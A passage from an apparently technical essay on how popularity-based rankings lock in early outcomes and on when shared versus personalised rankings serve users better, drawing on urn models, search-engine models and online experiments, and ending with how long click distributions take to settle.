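A little personalisation is enough to give each group its own order when most users read the whole list, but a common order is very hard to displace when few look past the top. If only 30% do, a common order can persist even when the rankings are fully separated, because item 1 can stay at the top of B's list on B's clicks alone (0.20 per user against 0.18).

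Group size also matters. If only one user in five belongs to B, item 1 always ends up on top of a shared list, because its average relevance is 0.52 against 0.28 for item 2, and it would get more clicks even from second place (0.31 per user against 0.28). B's list can keep item 2 on top only if B's own clicks outweigh those of a group four times as large, which requires 1 − λ to be below a quarter. So for any λ up to 0.75, including the apparent halfway point of 0.5, B always ends up with A's order. Between 0.75 and about 0.92 either order can last in B's list, and above that B always gets its own. Proposition 4 doesn't cover this case because it assumes two groups of equal size.

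### The same tastes in both groups

Suppose instead that the two groups want the same things, with relevance 0.5 for item 1 and 0.4 for item 2. This is the earlier two-item example, in which a shared list ends with the worse item on top in 27% of runs. A site might still split such users, for instance by region or device.

On average, a user who sees item 1 on top gives it 0.26 more clicks than item 2, and a user who sees item 2 on top gives it 0.10 more clicks than item 1. If two lists have different orders, item 1's lead always grows on average in the list where it is on top. In the other list, item 2's lead changes on average by 0.10 − 0.26(1 − λ) per pair of users, so it grows only if λ exceeds about 0.62. Below that value, the lists always end up in the same order, which may be the wrong one. Above it, two groups of people with identical tastes can permanently see different orders.

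Full separation amounts to two independent draws of the 27% risk:

| Final lists at λ = 1 | Probability | Item 1's share of all clicks | Clicks per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item 1 on top in both | 53% | 68% | 0.74 |
| One list of each kind | 40% | 56% | 0.72 |
| Item 2 on top in both | 7% | 43% | 0.70 |

When one ranking is split into two, the chance that everyone gets the wrong order falls from 27% to 7%, but the chance that at least one group does rises from 27% to 47%. Each user still has a 27% chance of getting the wrong order, and the average number of clicks per user stays at about 0.73.

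Splitting the ranking makes the total more predictable. With one list, item 1 ends up with either 68% or 43% of the clicks. If the site splits its users into very many groups with separate lists, then in every run about 27% of the groups end up with the wrong order, and item 1 gets about 61% of all clicks. The effect of chance on each group can't be seen in the site's totals. The Music Lab experiment had this structure, since its eight worlds were in effect eight groups with the same tastes and λ = 1.

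If groups' tastes differ enough, giving each group its own ranking removes the loss from using one order for everyone. Lock-in by chance still happens, but separately within each group.

The proviso matters when the groups disagree only mildly. Suppose items 1 and 2 have relevance 0.5 and 0.4 for group A, and 0.4 and 0.5 for group B. Repeating the drift analysis shows that all four arrangements can last for every λ above 0, including the one in which each group sees the other's favourite on top. With full separation, both groups get their own favourite on top in only 53% of runs, and both get the other group's favourite on top in 7%. By the same test as for a single list, a favourite is certain to end up on top of its own group's list only if it is more than 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as relevant as the other item.

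### Why a little sharing is sometimes enough

In the ranked list, groups with the same tastes can disagree permanently if they share few enough clicks, but with scores and α = 1, any sharing makes them agree. Suppose two websites have the same content and both groups have the same tastes. At α = 1 the click probabilities then equal the scores, so by the formula from Proposition 4's proof, the difference between the lists equals λ/(2 − λ) times itself. The difference must therefore be zero for any λ below 1.

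Urn models show the same contrast, which mathematicians have worked out in detail. *Interacting urn models with strong reinforcement* (Qin, 2023) considers two urns of black and red balls. At each step, each urn gets one new ball. With probability p, its colour is drawn from the contents of both urns together, and otherwise from that urn alone. So p runs in the opposite direction to λ, with 0 for separate urns and 1 for a common pool. The chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the number of balls of that colour, raised to a power α.

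At α = 1 (Pólya's urn), the shares of black balls in the two urns converge to the same number for any p above 0. For α above 1, Qin showed that if p is small enough, there is a positive probability that black dominates one urn and red the other. This disproved Launay's conjecture that any sharing would lead one colour to eventually take over both. At α = 2, any p up to 1/12 is small enough. If each urn draws on the common pool one time in twenty, for example, the urns can settle at about 97.4% and 2.6% black. If p is at least one half, one colour takes over both urns with probability 1 for any α above 1. When the weight of a colour grows exponentially with its number of balls, the critical value of p is exactly one half.

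A ranked list resembles a strongly reinforced urn in one respect, though it is not such an urn. Once a group's list has an order, the group's own clicks support that order more than a weak flow of outside clicks can undermine it.

### More items, changing groups, changing tastes

With more than two items, comparing drifts still shows which arrangements can last, although there are many possible arrangements. Three groups with ten items each have about 5 × 10¹⁹. Finding the probability of each is much harder. Germano and colleagues describe the distribution over final rankings as an open problem for more than two items, even with a single list and no engagement reward. To get formulas, they assume that an item's average rank falls linearly as its expected popularity without any ranking effect rises. This is exactly true for two items, and it fits their simulations with 20 items and 5,000 users.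 They conclude from their model that personalisation increases polarisation further, which agrees with the earlier results.

All these models also fix the groups in advance. A real site often infers a user's group from past clicks, and those clicks depend on the list the user saw. If the site misclassifies a user early on, the user will see the wrong group's list, click more on the items at the top, and so look more like a member of that group.

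Finally, the users' tastes don't change. This is why the gap between the groups in the ranked example stops at 67 points however long the site runs. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) drops that assumption and simulates users whose opinions respond to what the system recommends. Two groups that start with only slightly different opinions then drift further and further apart.

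## When a shared ranking serves users better, and when it does not

A site that splits its ranking stops one group's clicks from reordering another group's list. Whether this helps users depends on whether the other group's clicks held information they could use. The choices of people with other tastes are little help when you are looking for a restaurant. But everyone who wants to know whether a treatment is safe is looking for the same answer, so other people's clicks may help you find it.

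### Searches with one right answer

Germano and Sobbrio built their search engine model for questions like the one about the treatment, where users weigh a hunch against what most websites seem to say. Each of the M websites is right with probability q, a user's hunch is right with probability p, and a user's idea of the majority answer is correct with probability μ. Germano and Sobbrio assume that μq is larger than p, so what most sites seem to say is better evidence than a hunch, and users who cared only about being right would ignore their hunches. The weight γ on like-minded sites measures how far users depart from this behaviour.

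A site earns a weight of γ for agreeing with the hunch and 1 − γ for agreeing with the perceived majority. Its appeal, before its score is taken into account, is the sum of the weights it earns divided by the number of sites that give the same answer. Without the division, an answer would attract more people just because more sites repeat it. Clicks and scores then work as in the earlier examples with α = 1, except that appeal replaces relevance.

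Suppose there are 20 sites, γ = 0.33, p = 0.55, μ = 1 (so every user knows the majority view), and the majority is right. The 55% of users with the right hunch then click only majority sites. The other 45% are torn between their hunch and the majority view. If all scores are equal, a torn user clicks a dissenting site with probability 0.33, so dissenting sites get 0.45 × 0.33, or about 15%, of all clicks, whether there is one of them or nine. They also get this share in the long run if the order is shuffled for every user.

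With a popularity ranking, the outcome depends heavily on the number of dissenting sites. A single dissenting site starts with 5% of the total score but gets 15% of the clicks, so its score rises. Once its score reaches 15%, torn users pick it 62% of the time and it gets 28% of the clicks. At a score of 28% it gets 35%, and its share eventually settles at 38%. Its share can't exceed 45%, because only the torn users, who are 45% of all users, ever click it.

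Four dissenting sites start with 20% of the score and get the same 15% of clicks. Their scores fall, torn users see them less, and they end up with nothing.

For J dissenting sites with a total score of x, a torn user clicks one of them with probability

γx/J ÷ [γx/J + (1 − γ)(1 − x)/(M − J)]

The score settles where x equals 0.45 times this probability. Solving for x gives

x = [0.45γ(M − J) − (1 − γ)J] ÷ (γM − J)

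or zero once the numerator is negative. For J = 1 this is (2.82 − 0.67)/5.6, or 38%. If the dissenting sites are the ones that are right, the same formula applies with 0.55 in place of 0.45.

| Dissenting sites (of 20) | Their share of clicks if they are wrong | Their share of clicks if they are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38% | 50% |
| 2 | 29% | 42% |
| 3 | 14% | 30% |
| 4 | 0% | 9% |
| 5 to 9 | 0% | 0% |
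| Any number from 1 to 9, random order | 15% | 18% |

Germano and Sobbrio use "the advantage of the fewer" to mean that fewer sites with the same message can draw more traffic in total. Dissenting sites gain from a popularity ranking only if their share of the sites is smaller than the share of clicks they would get in random order. Here that share of clicks is 15%, which corresponds to three of the 20 sites, so the wrong sites gain only if there are at most two of them.

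Having more correct sites can lower the share of late users who read the right answer, even when correct sites are already the majority. That share is 100% when 16 of the 20 sites are right, but only 62% when 19 are.

The effect depends on users who weigh content against rank. At γ = 0 or γ = 1 no user does, and the number of sites makes no difference. The effect is also less extreme if some users misjudge which answer most sites give. At μ = 0.9, 4.5% of users have the wrong hunch and believe that most sites share it, so dissenting sites that are wrong always keep at least that share of clicks. Germano and Sobbrio found the same pattern in numerical examples with fixed places and single clicks instead of scores. They also assume that users draw no conclusions from the ranking. Users who could watch the ranking change and knew how others choose could work out the right answer with growing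 accuracy.

### Cats, dogs and 786 people

*The few-get-richer* studies this effect in a list with fixed places and exponential position bias β. Some users in the model prefer one class of items or the other, and the rest are indifferent. If the order didn't matter, indifferent users would split their clicks evenly between the two classes, so each item in the smaller class appeals to them more than each item in the larger one. If almost everyone is indifferent, an item from the smaller class overtakes the larger-class item just above it when the larger class is more than β times the size of the smaller one. With 20 items and β = 1.5, a class of up to seven items therefore ends up at the top, where it gets more than half of the clicks.

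To test this with people, the experimenters recruited 786 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants said whether they were a cat person, a dog person or neither. They then saw a vertical list of 20 buttons, each leading to a photo of a cat or a dog, and clicked one. Only three or four buttons fitted on the screen at a time. The cat buttons started at the top of the list and the dog buttons at the bottom.

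The site assigned participants at random to eight conditions of about 100 people each. Four conditions had different numbers of dog photos and sorted the buttons by clicks so far. The other four had the same sets of photos in a fixed order.

| Dog photos among the 20 | 17 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks on dogs, fixed order | 44% | 37% | 40% | 27% |
| Clicks on dogs, order by clicks | 53% | 69% | 76% | 71% |
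| Clicks on dogs, order by clicks, simulated with the same mix of people in each condition | 47% | 60% | 67% | 75% |

In the fixed order, more dog photos meant more clicks on dogs, with one small exception. With the popularity ranking, three dog photos together got more clicks than 17 did. Dog people made up 55% of the participants in both of these conditions, so a difference in taste doesn't explain the gap.

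The share was higher with eight dog photos than with three, which the theory does not predict. The condition with eight photos happened to have more dog people (64 of 99, against 56 of 101). The simulations in the last row remove this imbalance and use a β of 1.22, estimated from all the participants' clicks. In these simulations, the share falls steadily as the number of dog photos grows.

Each sorted condition was a single history of about 100 clicks, though, so the percentages could well have come out differently, as results did across the Music Lab worlds. The comparison between three and 17 photos is more convincing than any single percentage because the simulations, averaged over 1,000 runs, show a difference in the same direction.

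In the paper's model, banning a few unreliable news sites can backfire by increasing the total traffic to the rest, if users can recognise such sites and some seek them out. In the search engine example, removing one of two wrong sites raises the share of clicks on wrong answers from 29% to 38%. This holds only while demand for the wrong answer stays the same. A ban might also reduce that demand, which the model does not account for.

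### Popularity against random order

The advantage of the fewer can pull users towards wrong answers, but a popularity ranking can also gather scattered information and pass it on. Germano and Sobbrio measure which effect wins by the probability that a late user clicks a site with the right answer. They average over how many sites happen to be right, which depends on q. With the values used above, the formula gives:

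| Accuracy of each site (q) | Popularity ranking | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 96% | 84% |
| 0.80 | 91% | 85% |
| 0.85 | 85% | 86% |
| 0.90 | 79% | 87% |

(These figures leave out the rare cases in which the sites split ten to ten.)

Users of the popularity ranking end up worse informed when the sites are more accurate. At q = 0.7, typically about 14 sites are right and six are wrong. The clicks on wrong sites are spread across so many of them that each ranks low, and even users with the wrong hunch end up reading the right answer. At q = 0.9, typically only two sites are wrong, and the clicks are concentrated enough to move them to the top.

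Germano and Sobbrio's Proposition 3 gives the general conditions, for users who judge the majority view well (μ close to 1):

- If γ is low enough, a popularity ranking does at least as well as random order at any level of site accuracy. In the example, the limit is γ = 0.105. Below it, not even a single wrong site can hold on to its clicks.
- If γ is higher, a popularity ranking does better only while q is below a threshold, and the threshold falls as γ rises. At γ = 0.33 it lies at about 0.84.

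### Shared against separate rankings

One ranking shared by all groups tends to serve users better than a separate ranking for each group when ranking by popularity beats random order, and worse when random order beats popularity.

Suppose two groups of equal size differ only in γ, which is 0.2 in group A and 0.5 in group B. The other values stay the same, and the majority is right. The table shows the share of all clicks that go to wrong sites.

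| Wrong sites (of 20) | Random order | One shared ranking | Separate rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 37% | 36% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% | 20% |
| 3 | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 16% | 5% | 13% |
| 5 | 16% | 0% | 9% |
| 6 | 16% | 0% | 2% |

With four or more wrong sites, a shared ranking serves users better. When group B has its own ranking, it clicks wrong sites often enough to stop them from falling. In a shared ranking, group A's clicks go mostly to right sites and push the wrong ones down for everyone.

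When there are two wrong sites, a shared ranking serves users worse. With its own ranking, group A gives these sites only 1% of its clicks. In a shared ranking, group B's clicks move them to the top, and group A's share of clicks on the wrong sites rises to 21%, while group B's falls only from 38% to 35%.

The signs are opposite because both comparisons depend on the same feedback. In a popularity ranking, one user's click affects later users, and personalisation limits how far that effect spreads. Limiting the feedback hurts users when the feedback leads towards the right answer and helps them when it leads towards the wrong one. Separate rankings therefore often perform somewhere between a shared ranking and random order. In this example, when q = 0.7, late users read the right answer 95% of the time with a shared ranking, 92% with separate rankings and 83% with random order. When q = 0.9,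 the figures are 78%, 80% and 86%, so the shared ranking does worst.

Germano and Sobbrio's Proposition 5 states the same conditions as before: sharing does better when γ is low, or when γ is higher and q stays below a threshold. The half about high q is less secure than it looks, because the proof treats a shared ranking as if all users had the average γ, as does the proof about the gap between groups. Germano and Sobbrio illustrate the proof with groups that have γ = 0 and γ = 0.66. At q = 0.9 and μ = 1, averaging γ gives 79% right answers for the shared ranking, against 82% for separate ones. If each group keeps its own γ, the shared ranking gives 85%. Sharing is then better even though the sites are very accurate, because users with γ = 0 never click a wrong site, wherever it is ranked.

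All of this assumes that users want the same thing. Germano and Sobbrio note that personalisation might clearly do better when people want different things, as when they are choosing where to have dinner.

### When tastes differ

*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment that covers both cases. The researchers recruited 2,279 people in the United States, all under 30 or over 50, through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each participant had £2.50 and could either spend £1.70 of it on one of two quizzes about celebrities and fictional characters, which paid £0.45 per right answer, or keep the full amount and count zeros instead. Those who took a quiz could then rate it from one to five stars.

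In the markets with common tastes, one quiz was easier for everyone. In a pretest, people got 69% of the answers right on the easy quiz and 36% on the hard one. In the markets with differing tastes, each age group had a quiz suited to it. Pretest participants earned about £4.00 on the quiz for their own generation and £2.40 on the other.

The control groups saw no ratings. In the rating markets, people entered one at a time in sequences of 30, half of them young and half old, in random order. Each person saw the average and number of ratings that earlier people in the same sequence had given each quiz. Each type of market had 14 separate sequences, so the same market could be repeated many times, as in Music Lab.

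Bohren and colleagues also tried three alternatives in the markets with differing tastes. Some participants saw ratings separately for each age group. Others saw a quiz's ratings only after it had received five. A third set saw no ratings but got a recommendation from a statistical model that predicted earnings from age, gender, confidence and attitude to risk. The table compares the second half of each sequence with the control group, except for the recommendations, where it includes all participants in that condition.

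| Tastes | Information | Change in average earnings | Change in share of buyers who chose the better quiz for them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | Pooled ratings | +£0.43 | +42 points |
| Differing | Pooled ratings | −£0.04 (not significant) | −6 points (not significant) |
| Differing | Ratings by age group | +£0.35 | +19 points |
| Differing | Pooled ratings, hidden until there are five | −£0.05 (not significant) | +5 points (not significant) |
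| Differing | Algorithmic recommendation | +£0.31 | +43 points |

The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of £0.29 or more, two-thirds of the gain under common tastes, so a small sample alone doesn't explain why pooled ratings showed no effect when tastes differed.

This average combines a gain for young participants with an apparent loss for older ones. When the young people's quiz led by one more star, young participants earned £0.77 more and were 52 percentage points more likely to choose the quiz that suited them. Older participants were 27 percentage points less likely to choose theirs and earned about £0.19 less, though the difference in earnings is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Bohren and colleagues added this analysis after registering their plan, so it deserves a little less weight than the main comparisons.

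Which group gained depended on who arrived early. When more young people were in the first half of a sequence, more people in the second half chose the young people's quiz. The standard deviation of that quiz's share across the 14 sequences was 0.26, twice that expected for random groups from the control condition. Under common tastes, the better quiz received at least half of the late choices in 13 of the 14 sequences. Ratings made people converge in both kinds of market, but the quiz they converged on was nearly always the same only under common tastes.

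Hiding early ratings didn't solve this. Late choices no longer depended on the early participants' ages, but they depended on which quiz reached five ratings first, and the sequences differed from each other just as much.

The algorithm steered more people to the right quiz than the age-specific ratings did, and 91% of participants followed it. But average earnings were about the same, because people who took the right quiz earned £0.40 less with the algorithm than with age-specific ratings. One possible reason is that the model was fitted to people who had chosen to buy a quiz without any advice, so its recommendations may have drawn in people who would have been better off counting zeros. Bohren and colleagues looked for signs of this in the data but found no clear evidence.

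Two differences limit how far these results apply to rankings. Participants saw stars next to two quizzes, not a long ordered list, so position bias played little part. They also rated a quiz after taking it, 97% of buyers left a rating, and an extra pound of earnings was associated with about half a star more. Clicks are much poorer evidence of satisfaction, so a ranking by clicks would probably gain less from common tastes than these ratings did. The age-specific ratings ran only in markets with differing tastes, so the experiment can't show how much is lost by splitting ratings by age when tastes are the same.

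### When there is only one of each

Real tastes usually lie between the two extremes in this experiment. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, model the whole range. The value of an item to a person is

(1 − ρ) × quality + ρ × fit

An item's quality is the same for everyone, while its fit varies from person to person. At ρ = 0 everyone agrees on which item is best, and at ρ = 1 people's preferences have nothing in common. Without information, people choose without knowing quality or fit. A public ranking reveals quality, and personalised recommendations reveal both. The model has no feedback from clicks, so it measures the value of a good ranking of either kind once a site has one.

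Suppose first that n people choose among n items in unlimited supply, as with films on a streaming service. If quality and fit both follow a standard normal distribution, the highest quality among the items is roughly √(2 ln n) when n is large. With a public ranking, everyone takes the highest-quality item, and the average value is about (1 − ρ)√(2 ln n). With personalised recommendations, each person gets the item with the highest combined value, which is about √((1 − ρ)² + ρ²) × √(2 ln n).

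| ρ | Share of the possible gain that a public ranking achieves |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 24% |

So when tastes are similar, a public ranking gets nearly everything there is to get. Personalisation matters more as tastes diverge.

The result changes when supply is limited. Suppose there is only one of each item, as with flats to rent, and people choose one after another. Every item ends up with someone, so the average quality people receive is the same whatever they know. A public ranking of two flats with quality 8 and 4 affects who gets which, but the average is 6 either way. Besbes and colleagues prove that the value of a public ranking, averaged over all users, is exactly zero in this case, even when tastes are nearly identical.

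Recommendations that show users which options suit them still help, and the gain is proportional to ρ. If one of two people would be happier in the worse flat because it is near work, telling that person so makes both better off and reduces competition for the flat that everyone wants.

If there are at least as many buyers as items, sellers who know that buyers are better matched can charge more, so they take essentially all of the gain from the better matches. If there are more items than buyers, competition between sellers keeps prices down and the buyers benefit.

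### A rule of thumb and its exceptions

People should share a ranking if they would agree on the best items after trying them all, and otherwise have separate ones. The evidence for separate rankings when tastes differ is stronger. It includes a randomised experiment with real earnings, and it fits retail trials such as the one in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, where shoppers bought more with personalised lists than with bestseller lists. The case for sharing rests on Germano and Sobbrio's model and on the gains from pooling ratings when tastes are common, but the randomised experiment included no comparison of pooled and split ratings in that case.

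Even where there is one right answer, a shared popularity ranking can fail in two ways. The first is the advantage of the fewer, which does most damage when there are a few wrong sites and many right ones. The second is early luck. *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020) finds that the first few votes on question-and-answer sites can lock a worse answer into the top position, and that this is hard to rule out when the answers are close in quality. As in the earlier example of two groups with identical tastes, separate rankings would lower the chance that everyone gets the worse answer at once, but not each user's risk of getting it.

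Different tastes do not always justify separate rankings, either. If tastes differ only slightly, each group's list can independently lock in the wrong order, and a smaller group provides fewer clicks to learn from. News readers may be happier with a list that reflects their own side's clicks, but the gap between the groups then grows with λ, as in the simulations of D'Ignazi and colleagues. Someone who thinks voters should see the same stories could reasonably prefer a shared list even if each reader likes it less.

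## How long click distributions take to settle

The comparisons so far have concerned end states, such as which item finishes on top and what share of the clicks it gets. Catalogues and audiences change, so it also matters how soon a site gets there. Three different times are involved:

- the time until the order of the list stops changing
- the time until the click shares are close to their limits
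- the time until the starting point stops affecting the distribution of clicks

The order of the items can settle much sooner than their click shares. In the two-item example, where a shared popularity ranking may freeze with the worse item on top, the order usually settles within a few dozen users, but the shares need a few thousand users to come within about a percentage point of their limits. The first few clicks have a permanent effect.

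### When the order stops changing

*Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* proves that the order freezes but does not estimate when. *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes* (Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) offers one way to measure this, defining the duration of a contest between two items as the time of their last tie.

Suppose each user changes the lead by δ on average, with variance σ². After n users, the lead has grown by about δn, while chance has moved it by about σ√n in either direction. Chance has the larger effect until n reaches about σ²/δ².

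Schulte-Geers and Stadje (2016) show in *Small drift limit theorems for random walks* that σ²/δ² is exactly the average time of the last visit to zero for Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a random walk. The formula is also exact for a lead that changes by at most one click per user, as long as the probabilities stay the same. In the distribution they derive, the last visit comes before 0.45 times the average in half of cases and after 3.8 times the average in one case out of 20.

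In the two-item example, the better item's lead grows with probability 0.38 and shrinks with probability 0.12. The drift is 0.26 and the variance is 0.50 − 0.26² = 0.43, so the rule gives about 6 users. When the worse item leads, the drift is 0.10 and the variance is 0.45, so the rule gives 45 users. The worse item's lead therefore takes about seven times as long to exceed random variation.

In a popularity ranking, the drift reverses in favour of the new leader when the lead changes, but the rule assumes that it stays the same. With the reversal included, the last tie in the example comes after 9 users on average, whichever item wins. The figure of 45 therefore describes how long the worse item can still lose its lead, and overstates how long the items compete for the lead.

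Two stories with similar click rates take much longer to settle, because halving the drift quadruples the time. With ten equally appealing news stories and the position bias of 1.09 that D'Ignazi and colleagues estimated, the first story gets 14.3% of the clicks and the second 13.1%, a drift of only 0.012 clicks per user. The rule gives about 2,000 users for this pair. The exact average, which includes the reversal, is about 1,000 for this pair and about 2,000 for the bottom two places. Many neighbouring stories would therefore still be changing places at the end of that study's 250-user simulations.

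If clicks depend on the size of an item's count and not just on its rank, contests can last longer still. Jiang and colleagues study an urn in which an item gets the next click with probability proportional to its fitness times its count raised to a power. (The power has the same role as α in the search engine model of Germano and Sobbrio.)

With equally fit items and a power of at most 1/2, ties never stop. With a higher power there is a last tie, but it can come very late. At a power of 1, which is Pólya's urn, the probability that the last tie comes after t clicks falls as 1/√t, so the average number of clicks before the last tie is infinite.

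When one item is fitter and the power is below 1, the fitter item wins fairly quickly. When the power is above 1, the less fit item can win, and late ties are more common than between equally fit items. At a power of 2, waiting four times as long cuts the probability of a later tie to an eighth for equally fit items but only to a quarter for unequal ones. This is probably because, when the items are unequal, the less fit item is ahead at the tipping point between the two outcomes. A contest can stay near that point for a long time before it tips towards the fitter item, which then passes its rival late.

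### When the shares are close to their limits

Once the order stops changing, later clicks are draws with fixed probabilities, so the standard error of a share p after n such clicks is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an item with 60% of the clicks, the standard error is 0.031 after 250 clicks and falls to 0.01 after 2,400.

Now suppose the site gives three equal groups fully separate rankings. Each list gets only about 83 of the 250 clicks, and the standard error of the share in each list rises to 0.054. The site needs 750 clicks to bring it back to 0.031. In general, with fully separate rankings for G equal groups, the site needs about G times as many users for each list to be as settled as a single shared one. The last tie also comes about G times later, since a list changes only when a member of its own group clicks.

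The site's totals don't show this loss of accuracy, just as they don't show lock-in by group. If the three groups behave alike, an item's share of all 250 clicks is still accurate to about 0.031.

Partial personalisation costs much less. If the groups click alike, N clicks on the whole site are worth as much to each list, at a degree of personalisation λ, as this number of equally weighted clicks:

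(N/G) × (1 + (G − 1)(1 − λ))² ÷ (1 + (G − 1)(1 − λ)²)

| λ | Two groups | Three groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% of N | 100% of N |
| 0.5 | 90% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 74% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 47% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |

Halfway personalisation thus wastes only about a tenth of the data, and most of the loss comes as λ approaches 1.

The argument weakens when tastes differ, because pooled clicks then settle on an average of the groups' relevances. Suppose item 1 has relevance 0.6 for group A and 0.2 for group B. The pooled record tends towards 0.4, which is wrong by 0.2 for both groups however many clicks the site collects. A's own record has a lower average squared error than the pooled record after about four members of each group have looked at the item. If the relevances are 0.5 and 0.4, this takes about 50 members of each group.

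Different measures also don't all level off together. In the simulations of *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), users choose partly from recommenders that keep learning from earlier choices. The concentration of all users' combined consumption rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling, while the concentration of each individual's consumption keeps rising throughout.

### When the starting point stops mattering

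If a ranked list can settle permanently into any of several orders, its early clicks have a lasting effect. The influence of the starting point fades only if the process has a single possible long-run distribution.

In *The Limits of Popularity-Based Recommendations, and the Role of Social Ties*, Bressan, Leucci and colleagues (2016) analyse a market in which users repeatedly buy products such as meals or concert tickets. With probability f, a user picks someone to trust and copies one of that person's past purchases; otherwise, the user buys according to personal taste.

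Their condition is that "the past fades away". Raghavan explains in *Three One results on recommendation systems*, a set of slides on the same work, that the weight on a purchase made at any fixed time must eventually go to zero. Under this condition, expected market shares converge to a limit that depends on tastes, on f and on who trusts whom, but not on what people bought before the recommendations began.

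Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B prefer a product, and f = 0.5. If everyone copies from both groups equally, the product ends up with 65% of A's purchases and 35% of B's. If people copy only within their own group, the shares stay at 80% and 20%. Personalisation changes the limit here, but the starting shares don't affect it in either case.

Even an all-time popularity ranking that weights every purchase equally meets the condition, because one purchase among t has a weight of 1/t. Such a ranking can still lock in. Two other features of the model prevent lock-in: users sometimes ignore the recommendation, and a product's chance of being recommended is proportional to its share. When Bressan and colleagues made that chance proportional to the square of the share, results varied widely between networks and depended heavily on the products' starting shares.

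They also show that, with equal weight on all past purchases, the gap between the expected shares and their limit shrinks at least as fast as t^(f − 1), where f is the highest value for any user. The starting conditions can therefore affect the shares for longer when people rely more on recommendations. At f = 0.2, ten times as many purchases cut the bound to about a sixth. At f = 0.9, they cut it by only a fifth, and halving it takes about 1,000 times as many purchases.

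Shorter memory does not make the current shares settle. In a simulation where recommendations drew only on each person's last 100 purchases, the largest gap between any user's share and the limit fell at first and then hovered around 0.22. A share based on 100 purchases has a standard error of up to 0.05, and among about 100,000 users the largest error would be around 0.22, so the remaining gap looks like sampling noise. Each user's average over the whole history still converged.

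### Friends, popularity and quality

In the model of Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026), in *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*, memory is even shorter. Users choose among channels, such as those on YouTube, and at each step a user's attention to a channel is

social weight × engagement with the channel among the people who influence the user
+ popularity weight × the channel's share of all engagement
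+ quality weight × the channel's quality

The three weights add up to 1. The user then engages with each channel independently, with a probability equal to this attention, so they may engage with several channels or none. There is no ranked list. The platform's influence is the popularity term, which uses only the engagement of the previous step.

Without the quality term, one channel eventually gets all the engagement in a network where everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others. Once everyone engages with channel 1 and nobody with the others, attention to channel 1 is exactly 1 and attention to the others is 0, so nothing can change. Chance can lead to such a monopoly from any other state, so lock-in doesn't require a long record of past clicks. If the popularity weight is also zero, the channels no longer compete for a fixed total, and several can survive.

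Which channel wins depends partly on where its first supporters are. Ravazzi and colleagues consider two communities, where the first takes 8% of its social influence from the second and the second takes 42% from the first. If everyone in the first community supports a channel, that channel has 84% of the possible support, weighted by influence, however small the community is. The popularity term depends on the number of supporters instead, so it can offset a small community's advantage.

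If every user has a positive quality weight and all qualities are strictly between 0 and 1, the process can move from any state to any other in a single step. It therefore has a unique stationary distribution, and long-run averages are the same in every run.

Ravazzi and colleagues also show that, for n users, m channels and a smallest quality weight γ, the mixing time is at most about γ^(−nm) × ln(1/ε) steps, where ε is the accepted distance from the stationary distribution. With 20 users, 3 channels and γ = 0.1, the bound is of the order of 10⁶⁰ steps, which at one step per second is far longer than the roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds since the Big Bang.

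The size of the number comes from the method of proof, which compares two copies of the process that start in different states but use the same random numbers. The copies are certain to match after a step in which quality alone decides all 60 combinations of user and channel, and the chance of that is 0.1⁶⁰. In practice the copies could become alike gradually. The bound proves that the effect of the starting state wears off but gives almost no information about how fast.

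The noisy voter model, a simpler relative, shows how loose such a bound can be. In this model, people copy the opinion of a random contact and occasionally adopt a random opinion. Ramadas (2014), in *Mixing of the Noisy Voter Model*, proves that on any network of n people the mixing time grows only with the logarithm of n. For 20 people who choose at random in a tenth of their updates, the proof gives an upper bound of 44 updates per person for ε = 1/4. *Cutoff for the noisy voter model* (2014) sharpens this to a formula for large n, which would give about 15, and shows that the distribution of opinions approaches the stationary distribution abruptly.

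Ramadas's argument doesn't carry over directly to channels, because it relies on people copying one contact at a time, whereas one extra click on a channel changes its popularity for everyone at once. When the quality weight is small, the true mixing time is long.

### Long reigns

Settling can be slow because a monopoly is metastable, meaning it can last a long time before it breaks. While channel 1 has a monopoly, a user skips it with probability γ × (1 − its quality) and tries a given rival with probability γ × the rival's quality. The chance of the monopoly breaking at any step is therefore roughly proportional to γ, and the average wait for this to happen is proportional to 1/γ.

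For 20 users, 3 channels of quality 0.5 and γ = 0.001, the bounds that Ravazzi and colleagues derive put the chance of leaving a monopoly between 0.5% and 3% per step. The first exit therefore comes after 33 to 200 steps on average, and the exact average is 34. An exit only means that at least one user did something different. If a single user tries a rival, the rival has one of 21 engagements and only about a one in 20 chance of taking over. By this rough estimate, the dominant channel changes about once in 1,000 steps, even though a strict monopoly lasts about 34.

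As γ goes to zero, the share of time the process spends in monopolies approaches 1. For 20 users, 3 channels and a popularity weight of 0.5, the inequality behind this theorem is informative only if γ is below about 10⁻⁴⁸. For larger weights, the evidence comes from simulations.

In one set of simulations, 500 users followed five channels with qualities from 0.1 to 0.9, and each of 60 runs lasted 5,000 steps. With a quality weight of 0.8, the channels' long-run popularity followed the order of their quality. With a quality weight of 0.1 and the rest split evenly between friends and popularity, channels of different quality had similar ranges of popularity, and in some runs a worse channel became very popular. The ranges were also wide with a quality weight of 0.01 and a popularity weight of 0.9.

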